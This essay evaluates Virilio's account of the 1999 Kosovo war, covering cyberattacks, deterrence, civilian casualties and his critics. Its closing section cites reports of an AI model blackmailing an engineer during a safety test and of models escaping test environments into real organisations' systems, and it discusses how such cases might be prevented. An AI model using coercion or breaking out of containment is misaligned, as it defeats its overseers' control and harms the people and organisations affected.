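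The Georgia Tech Research Institute, not Microsoft, developed FalconView for the US Air National Guard. It ran on Microsoft Windows, which may explain the confusion. *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView* traces it to a request from F-16 pilots in 1990. According to Georgia Tech, it displays maps and lets the user mark features such as no-fly zones and obstacles on the ground. Georgia Tech also confirms that Gates gave it a chapter in his book, Gates (1999). But *Time* printed an extract from the book, *Bill Gates' New Rules*, in an issue dated two days before the bombing began, so whatever Gates wrote about bridges, he was not reporting on how NATO destroyed these.

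FalconView only helps a pilot plan how to reach a target that people have chosen, and in this war those people sometimes included the president of France. Virilio complained more broadly that technology has replaced "a human being with moral responsibilities", and he mentioned Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine goes off automatically and can't be stopped. NATO had nothing like that in Kosovo, but a milder version of the worry is reasonable. John Pyles, who leads FalconView's development, says that pilots can rehearse a mission "almost like a video game", and those who do may find it easier to forget that there are people on the bridge.

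Virilio, who had been warning about velocity since the 1970s, missed the line in Gates that best suited his purposes. The extract opens with a prediction, which Gates meant as advice to managers, that the 2000s would be "about velocity".

### What happened on the computers

Most people would not call any of these three cases a cyberattack. The Pentagon's lawyers separated older ways of attacking information, such as bombing an exchange or jamming a radar, from computer network attack, in which someone breaks into another country's computers and may do no physical damage. Virilio used "cyberwar" for any attack on "the information systems of life itself". He also said that it has nothing to do with the destruction caused by bombs and grenades, which is awkward because his main example was dropped from an aircraft.

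Whether fibres or a virus cause a blackout matters a great deal to anyone planning a war. NATO could drop the fibres only by flying aircraft over Serbia, which a country without such an air force could not have done. An attack through a network would need no aircraft. Virilio could reply that the means do not matter because a hospital loses power either way, and for the patients that is true.

NATO made very little use of that kind of attack. Graham (1999), in *Military Grappling With Guidelines For Cyber Warfare*, reported that the Pentagon considered hacking into Serbian networks to disrupt military operations and basic civilian services, but decided against it. Officials cited legal doubts and untested weapons, and said that some Yugoslav systems were too rudimentary or too decentralised to attack in this way. American forces did attack some of the computers that ran the Serbian air defences,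 but they did so from jamming aircraft, not over a computer network. The plan for information operations was ready only by the middle of the war and relied largely on older methods, such as bombarding the Yugoslav leadership with faxes.

Other officials made it sound more impressive. In AP's *Military chief says US made computer attacks on Yugoslavia* (1999), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Henry Shelton, says that "we in fact employed some of our systems". He may have meant the jamming aircraft, which would agree with Graham's report. In Nextgov's *Kosovo ushered in cyberwar* (1999), a retired air force general, Thomas McInerney, says that the Serbian network was hard-wired and therefore difficult to attack, but guesses that the Americans "probably did it".

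Pro-Serbian hackers did attack NATO over the internet, mainly with pings, short messages that one computer sends to another to check that it is running. According to Nextgov's *Serbs launch cyberattack on NATO* (1999), they sent so many that NATO's web server could not respond to anyone else. They also sent a virus called Happy 99, and one person was sending NATO 2,000 e-mails a day. The public could not reach the site for several days. In CBS News' *Belgrade's Cyber-Assault* (1999), NATO official Chris Scheurweghs said that this was not an actual hack and that the classified server had no link to the public one. Visitors later returned, and the site was soon handling well over twice its pre-war traffic.

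Abel (1999), in *Hackers Keep Allies on the Defensive*, adds that officials briefly shut down the White House website after an intrusion, and that Chinese hackers defaced two American government departments' websites after the embassy bombing. These attacks embarrassed the governments concerned but had no visible effect on the air war.

Virilio was wrong that Kosovo was a war of computer attacks on infrastructure, but he was right that people in the Pentagon wanted to be able to fight one. Graham describes planners who imagined soldiers at computer terminals shutting down power plants, interrupting telephone services, crashing trains and disrupting financial systems. Officials also warned that such attacks could have "cascading effects" on civilian life.

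### Would it deter anyone?

A nuclear threat deters because the threatened government knows who is making it, believes that the weapons will work, and cannot hope to repair the damage. A threat of cyberattack is weaker in all three respects. The Pentagon's lawyers warned that it may be very difficult to trace an attack to a foreign state or to establish its motive. The pings against NATO first seemed to come from Belgrade and then from all over the world. A government cannot show off a cyberweapon as it can a missile, because an enemy who learns which flaw the weapon exploits can fix it. Damaged systems also often recover, and repairs can get faster with practice. The graphite bombs were not strictly cyberweapons, but Serbia's repair crews took about a quarter of the time on their second attempt.

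Virilio's comparison with 1945 has another problem. Building an atomic bomb then took a vast industrial programme, so one country could have a monopoly for a few years, but the lawyers describe the equipment for a network attack as cheap and easy to get. The United States was also unusually exposed because it depended on computers more than most of its enemies did. Yugoslavia's rudimentary systems gave it some protection, so the countries Washington most wanted to deter might have been the hardest to threaten this way.

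It is also unclear where an integral accident would stop. If everyone feels it, the attacker does too. The lawyers thought the ban on indiscriminate weapons might apply to malicious code that spreads from a military system to essential civilian services or to neutral countries. Nuclear deterrence has relied on a similar danger to the attacker for decades, because each side expects the other to retaliate and so holds back. But that depends on each side knowing whom to retaliate against.

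Virilio's claim is more defensible if he meant only that the power to disable a country's infrastructure gives a government leverage, as it clearly did in June 1999. But NATO was then coercing a country it had already bombed heavily, and its threat relied on explosives. Deterrence means preventing an act before it starts, and NATO's threats had failed to prevent the expulsions from Kosovo. Governments also haven't treated nuclear weapons as obsolete. Every state that had them in 1999 still has them, and North Korea has since built its own.

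### The arms race and the remedy

Virilio expected governments to want more weapons of the old kind. He told Armitage that the war had ended a roughly ten-year pause in the arms race. He reasoned that powerful states no longer accepted the sovereignty of others, so governments that feared an intervention like the one in Kosovo would hurry to protect themselves. As evidence, he cited anti-missile weapons, drones, new Russian Sukhoi aircraft and the "tons of money" that India and Pakistan were spending on atomic weapons.

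The reasoning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the second deterrence. If weaker states concluded from Kosovo that they needed nuclear weapons, then nuclear deterrence was becoming more important. India and Pakistan are also a bad example of the war's effects, because both had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, ten months before it began. World military spending started to rise again around the end of the 1990s, but the sharp American increases came after the attacks of September 2001, and it is hard to say how much Kosovo contributed to the rest of the rise.

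Russia's campaign at the United Nations would have been a better example for him. Graham reports that Russia sought a resolution banning particularly dangerous information weapons, and warned that information operations "might lead to an escalation of the arms race". The Clinton administration replied that it was too early to draft general principles. American officials suspected Russia of trying to hold back a technology in which it lagged.

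Virilio's remedy was a democratic "technological culture". He said that societies have an artistic and a literary culture, but that most people, including cabinet ministers and even defence ministers, do not understand technology well enough to judge it. He argued that society therefore has no control over how technology develops, and he considered this one of the gravest threats to democracy. His own account of FalconView suggests that such a culture was needed, but he did not say who would teach it or which decisions it would change.

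Given the events of 1999, Virilio might have asked more specifically that governments publish their reasons and rules while people can still argue about them. ARTICLE 19 could not find out what Serbian television had broadcast that would justify its removal. The Pentagon's lawyers finished their assessment in May, during the bombing, but the public did not see it until November, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon labels computer morphing a war crime* (1999).

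## What do critics object to, and how well does the book answer them?

Virilio's critics mostly attack his work in general, and some were writing before *Strategy of Deception* came out. But the political objection is specific to the Kosovo war. It is that Virilio seemed to be complaining about the television coverage while Serbian forces were burning the villages of the people NATO said it was fighting for.

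### A crusade without a cross

Virilio told Paolozzi that a humanitarian war is a contradiction in terms, and that fighting one would be like reinventing the crusades without the cross. The European Graduate School quotes a similar phrase of his, "secular holy war". He dismissed the right of intervention as a trick. This doctrine holds that outsiders may enter a country to protect its people. His friend Rony Brauman, a former president of Médecins sans Frontières, had just written about the doctrine in *Le Monde*, and Virilio agreed with him that it was ambiguous and dangerous.

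Virilio argued that rights need a state. He said that justice cannot be separated from the rule of law, and that human rights had always referred to people who belonged to a nation. He thought judges were now replacing those rights with the rights of isolated individuals, which he considered a danger to civil peace. He made a larger accusation in the sentence on page 57 about abolishing the state instead of the bomb. By charging the state with "nationalist" crimes, he wrote, governments excused the military, industrial and scientific complex that had spent a century inventing weapons. The US Senate had refused that month to ratify a treaty banning nuclear tests, which gave him fresh evidence that nobody was abolishing the bomb.

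If people's rights depend on their state, the Kosovo Albanians had nobody to appeal to, because their own state was driving them out. The war also did not abolish the nation state. Serbia still exists, and NATO helped to create another state, Kosovo, which declared independence in 2008.

Many supporters of the bombing were also thinking of Bosnia, where in July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered some 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, a town that UN peacekeepers had promised to protect. They did not want to wait for the same to happen in Kosovo. Serbian forces killed around 10,000 Albanians there, most of them after the bombing began. Opponents infer that the bombing set off the killing, while supporters answer that expulsions on such a scale must have taken some preparation. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which the Swedish government set up after the war, concluded in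 2000 that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". That seems about right, though it leaves open whether bombing was a sensible way to intervene.

Virilio's answer to Paolozzi about the refugees, that only the direction of the ethnic cleansing had changed, omits a very large change. By then, in late October, most of the people whom Yugoslav forces had expelled were back in Kosovo. He had a point about the Serbs and Roma. Far fewer of them left, but they made up much of their communities, and they left while NATO's soldiers were in the province. His other complaint, that Milošević was still in power, remained true for another year.

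### Who died under the bombs

As a child, Virilio was bombed by the side he wanted to win. *Sometimes scary speed, power and the AI race* (Bashir, 2026) recounts that in September 1943, when Virilio was 11, American bombers aiming for the port of Nantes hit the city centre. Two raids killed about 1,400 people. Virilio later told an interviewer that war was his "university".

Virilio described Kosovo to Paolozzi as a war for human rights, waged from the sky, in which almost all the dead were civilians. That is an exaggeration, since by the usual estimates NATO killed about two members of the Yugoslav security forces for every civilian. But if about one in three of the dead were civilians, that is still a poor record for a campaign whose commanders had the most accurate weapons in history and said they were fighting for human rights.

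The figure of about 500 civilian deaths comes from Human Rights Watch, whose researchers visited many of the bomb sites in August 1999. Its report, *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000), documents 90 incidents in which NATO killed civilians. More than half of the victims died in Kosovo. Near Đakovica on 14 April, pilots flying high enough to avoid Serbian missiles mistook a column of Albanian refugees for a military convoy and killed about 70 of them. Human Rights Watch concluded that NATO had violated the laws of war, but found no evidence of war crimes.

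A committee advising the prosecutor of the Hague tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked with a similar total. In June 2000 it recommended against opening an investigation, because the law was unclear or investigators were unlikely to get enough evidence. It saw no sign that NATO had set out to kill civilians. But it treated NATO's public statements as generally reliable, and noted that NATO had answered its questions in general terms without addressing particular incidents.

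These deaths support a better argument than the one about contradictions: a government can sincerely want to protect people and still choose a method that puts them at greater risk to protect its own pilots. Virilio could have made that argument without any theory of the state. He did not rule out intervening in Kosovo, but his position is incomplete because he did not tell Paolozzi what kind of intervention he would have supported.

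### Virtual war and virtuous war

Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer, shared Virilio's worry about war at a distance but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared the war to a football game and expanded on the comparison in *Virtual War: Kosovo and Beyond* (2000). According to Danial Duda's review, war becomes virtual when NATO minimises casualties while doing the enemy as much damage as possible. Virilio would have agreed with that, and with the fear Ignatieff's publisher attributes to him, that such wars are so much easier to fight that they could become the way superpowers impose their will.

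But Ignatieff did not object to the principle. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, he faulted Western governments for failing to "back principle with decisive military force". If the problem with Kosovo was that NATO would kill for human rights but would not risk its soldiers' lives, the remedy is to risk them. For Virilio, a ground invasion would still have been a crusade. Ignatieff's position is easier to apply, because it gives a government something to do when another massacre like Srebrenica is coming. But it also requires voters to accept their own soldiers' deaths in a war that does not threaten them, and in 1999 few NATO governments were willing to ask for that.

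James Der Derian, an American scholar of international relations, was much closer to Virilio and had edited a collection of his writings. Der Derian (2000), in *Virtuous war/virtual theory*, puts Virilio "at the head of the pack" of the French thinkers who influenced him. He defines virtuous war as the technical ability and ethical imperative to threaten violence and, if necessary, carry it out from a distance, with few or no casualties on one's own side. He points out that most people can give the American death toll for the Gulf War or the 1993 raid in Mogadishu but have no figure for the other side's dead. His main fear is that in a war rehearsed and fought on screens "one learns how to kill but not to take responsibility for it".

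Despite that debt, Der Derian disagrees with Virilio about what drives the change. He says new technology does not make a revolution on its own, and that this technology might do so only because the United States had attached it to a moral mission of spreading democracy. Where Virilio saw the state disappearing, Der Derian saw sovereignty regaining strength through scares about rogue states and terrorists. He also thought the Pentagon exaggerated the threat of cyberattack, on which Virilio was building a theory of deterrence. The Pentagon had counted some 22,000 attacks on its networks in a year, but a consultant Der Derian cites attributed all but 1,000 of them to recreational hackers.

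The two men also worked differently. Der Derian watched tanks manoeuvre at an army training centre in the Mojave Desert and talked to the soldiers, sometimes about the Virilio paperback in his back pocket. Armitage (2000) remarks in *Beyond Postmodernism?* that Virilio rarely left Paris.

### Does technology decide everything?

Virilio's case for putting technology first rests on his reading of history. He wrote in *Speed and Politics* (1977) that "history progresses at the speed of its weapons systems". He argued, for example, that the walled cities of feudal Europe disappeared because faster and more mobile weapons made their walls useless, whereas a Marxist would explain the change through trade and class. In his interview with Armitage, he said that Kosovo had given new momentum to what he now called the military-scientific complex.

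The American critical theorist Douglas Kellner objects that Virilio replaces Marx's economic determinism with a military one. Kellner's *Virilio, War, and Technology* cites nothing that Virilio published after 1998, so he is judging the earlier work. He admires Virilio on war, but thinks Virilio took a model that fits missiles and applied it to everything that contains a computer chip. He calls the result "technophobic" and says it lacks a systematic theory of what technology is. He also says it leaves people out almost entirely, ignoring how companies, governments and ordinary users fight over who will control a new technology and what it will be for.

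An episode from the Kosovo war supports Kellner. The Belgrade authorities took the independent radio station B92 off the air on the day the bombing began, but its journalists kept broadcasting over the internet. For nine days the network that Virilio called a bomb carried uncensored news out of Serbia, until officials silenced the station by seizing its offices. The outcome depended on the officials' control of the police rather than on anything inherent in the internet.

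But Kellner erred in the other direction by being too hopeful. He contrasted the old military capitalism with a softer, less violent "Microsoft capitalism", built on personal computers and entertainment. American pilots were already planning their missions with FalconView on personal computers, so the two kinds of capitalism were not as separate as he thought. Kellner also quotes a passage in which Virilio says he does not claim to define the situation and only tries "to reveal tendencies". That is a fair answer to the charge of determinism, but Virilio does not stick to it, since his claim that software has replaced Napoleon describes more than a tendency.

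The sociologist Mike Drake published his criticism on 30 June 1999, before the book appeared. In *They Made a Desert and Called it Peace*, Drake (1999) surveys writers on high-tech war and says that Virilio and others implicitly deny that society gives us a separate standpoint from which to judge military technology. If weapons and strategy have shaped all of social life, nothing outside them remains to judge them by. Drake applies the word "determinist" to two of the other writers, Chris Hables Gray and Manuel De Landa, but not to Virilio, and he grants that all of them wrote pertinent criticism of the Gulf War.

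Drake thinks such writers miss how ethnic cleansing worked in Kosovo. He describes it as a development of counter-insurgency, in which a government holds a territory by spreading fear and displacing people, and turns neighbours against each other along ethnic lines. This requires only light firearms, which people can use with little training. He thinks NATO's air campaign never engaged with this process, so he asks whether NATO really intervened at all. I think this is the most damaging objection to Virilio's account, because a theory of satellites and signals explains so little of the violence that NATO went to war over.

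Virilio did address this elsewhere, telling Paolozzi that private war was returning to Europe after centuries, with militias, paramilitaries and military entrepreneurs like the medieval *condottieri*. He named Yugoslavia, Colombia and Chechnya, and blamed globalisation and privatisation, which are social causes. But he did not connect these gunmen to the orbital war, and he admitted to Armitage that none of the new technology would stop the militias in Kosovo.

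Virilio clearly had a standpoint. Armitage describes him as a humanist and a practising Christian, and his judgements on the war are moral. Kellner's complaint that Virilio never sets out the principles behind these judgements is harder to answer.

### Physics, facts and exaggeration

Virilio openly defended his way of writing. "I don't believe in explanations," he says in a passage Kellner quotes. "I believe in suggestions". He complained that France had no tolerance for irony, wordplay or arguments that go to excess.

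The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont gave Virilio a chapter in *Intellectual Impostures* (1998), their attack on the misuse of science by French theorists, which came out in French two years before the Kosovo book. They accused him in particular of confusing speed with acceleration, which a theorist of speed ought to keep apart. An airliner cruising at a steady 900 kilometres an hour is fast but is not accelerating.

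Armitage replies that Sokal and Bricmont were wrong to class Virilio as a postmodernist, noting that he draws on modern sources such as the phenomenologists Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, dislikes Nietzsche, and regularly cites Einstein on general relativity. Armitage may well be right about the label, but he does not answer the charge about physics, because Virilio's use of Einstein is what Sokal and Bricmont were complaining about.

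The physics matters to the argument of the Kosovo book. Virilio told Armitage that "Globalisation is the speed of light. And it is nothing else!" Yet telegraph wires were already carrying signals at a good fraction of the speed of light in the 1840s. The main changes by the 1990s were that signals could carry more information and cost less to send. A telegraph operator could report a tank's position almost at once, but could not send live video of it. Capacity and price explain the Hunter drone far better than speed does, and Virilio has no term for either.

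He was careless with ordinary facts too, often in a way that suited his theory. To show how quickly images affect people, he told Armitage that someone filmed the Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, sent the tape to a television station, and "within hours" riots broke out. In fact, the beating took place in March 1991, and people had been watching the tape for more than a year when the officers' acquittal by a jury set off the riots in April 1992.

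Armitage's last defence of Virilio is that there may be little point in establishing the truth of his thought, because his writings are ethical and emotional responses to technology. This concedes too much. Virilio himself said that the wars since 1984 had proved his book on the logistics of perception "totally correct", so he plainly thought it could be true or false. Armitage also credits him with having forecast later developments "almost without exception", which only makes sense if one checks the forecasts against events. Some of them were right. In October 1999 Virilio told Paolozzi that power was passing to people who control information, and named Vladimir Putin and the younger George Bush as the probable next presidents of Russia and the United States. But he expected Yevgeny Primakov to succeed Putin, and Bush's link to the CIA was that his father had once run it.

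### How reviewers received it

English-language reviews of *Strategy of Deception* are hard to find. On the book's page, its publisher, Verso, quotes Publishers Weekly calling Virilio "a refreshing antidote to the 'global village' mantra of Net gurus", but the line comes from a 2000 review of a different book, *The Information Bomb*. Verso also cut the first half of the sentence, in which the reviewer says that "many of his prognoses are exaggerated" and that his prose can be hard going. The reviewer also thought Virilio had accused the United States of waging an information war "without much evidence".

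Of the other two endorsements, one from *Libération* calls Virilio an original thinker but doesn't mention any book. The other, from the *Guardian*, recommends him to readers trying to understand America's "war of prevention", which seems to refer to the years after 2001. Verso's description also misspells his name as "Virillo" throughout.

Armitage, who did more than anyone to bring the book to English readers, summarises its argument in one short paragraph of *Beyond Postmodernism?* without assessing it. He had been franker in New Left Review about its predecessor, *La bombe informatique*, calling its tone "often manic" and its evidence "capricious" while still recommending it warmly. Much the same judgement could apply to what Virilio told him about Kosovo.

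### Virilio and the AI race

Two recent essays apply Virilio to the race to build more powerful AI, and both start from other books of his. Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, wants technological progress to slow down. In *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, he takes from *Speed and Politics* the idea that power belongs to whoever can identify and destroy a target fastest. From *Crepuscular Dawn* (2002), a book of conversations, he takes a history of speed in which engines moved bodies faster, telecommunications then collapsed distance, and tiny machines would eventually feed information directly into people.

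Owen also corrects Virilio, though he doesn't dwell on it. He calls nation states "decaying but not yet obsolete" and describes governments pulling multinational companies back into geopolitics. He presents the digital world as dependent on undersea cables, data centres, water, energy and minerals, all of which have physical locations. This is hard to reconcile with Virilio's claim that immense territories now amount to nothing.

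Bashir, who studies AI-generated media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argues that three of Virilio's ideas explain the present moment in AI "better than anything written since". The first, from *The Original Accident* (2005), is that each invention brings its own kind of accident, as the ship brought the shipwreck. The second, from *Speed and Politics*, is that speed takes away the time to think. The third is that globally connected systems can fail everywhere at once. This is the integral accident, which Virilio had used to explain Kosovo.

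Bashir's examples of AI accidents include a model that blackmailed an engineer during one of Anthropic's safety tests, criminals who used AI agents for extortion, and models that got out of test environments into real organisations' systems. Only the last is much like a shipwreck, because the criminals acted deliberately and the blackmail happened in a test designed to look for such behaviour. Virilio blurred the same line when he called a deliberate blackout an accident. The distinction matters for prevention, since stopping an extortionist and containing a test take different measures. Shipwrecks still happen, but far less often than they used to, because people worked out why particular ships sank and built the next ones differently.
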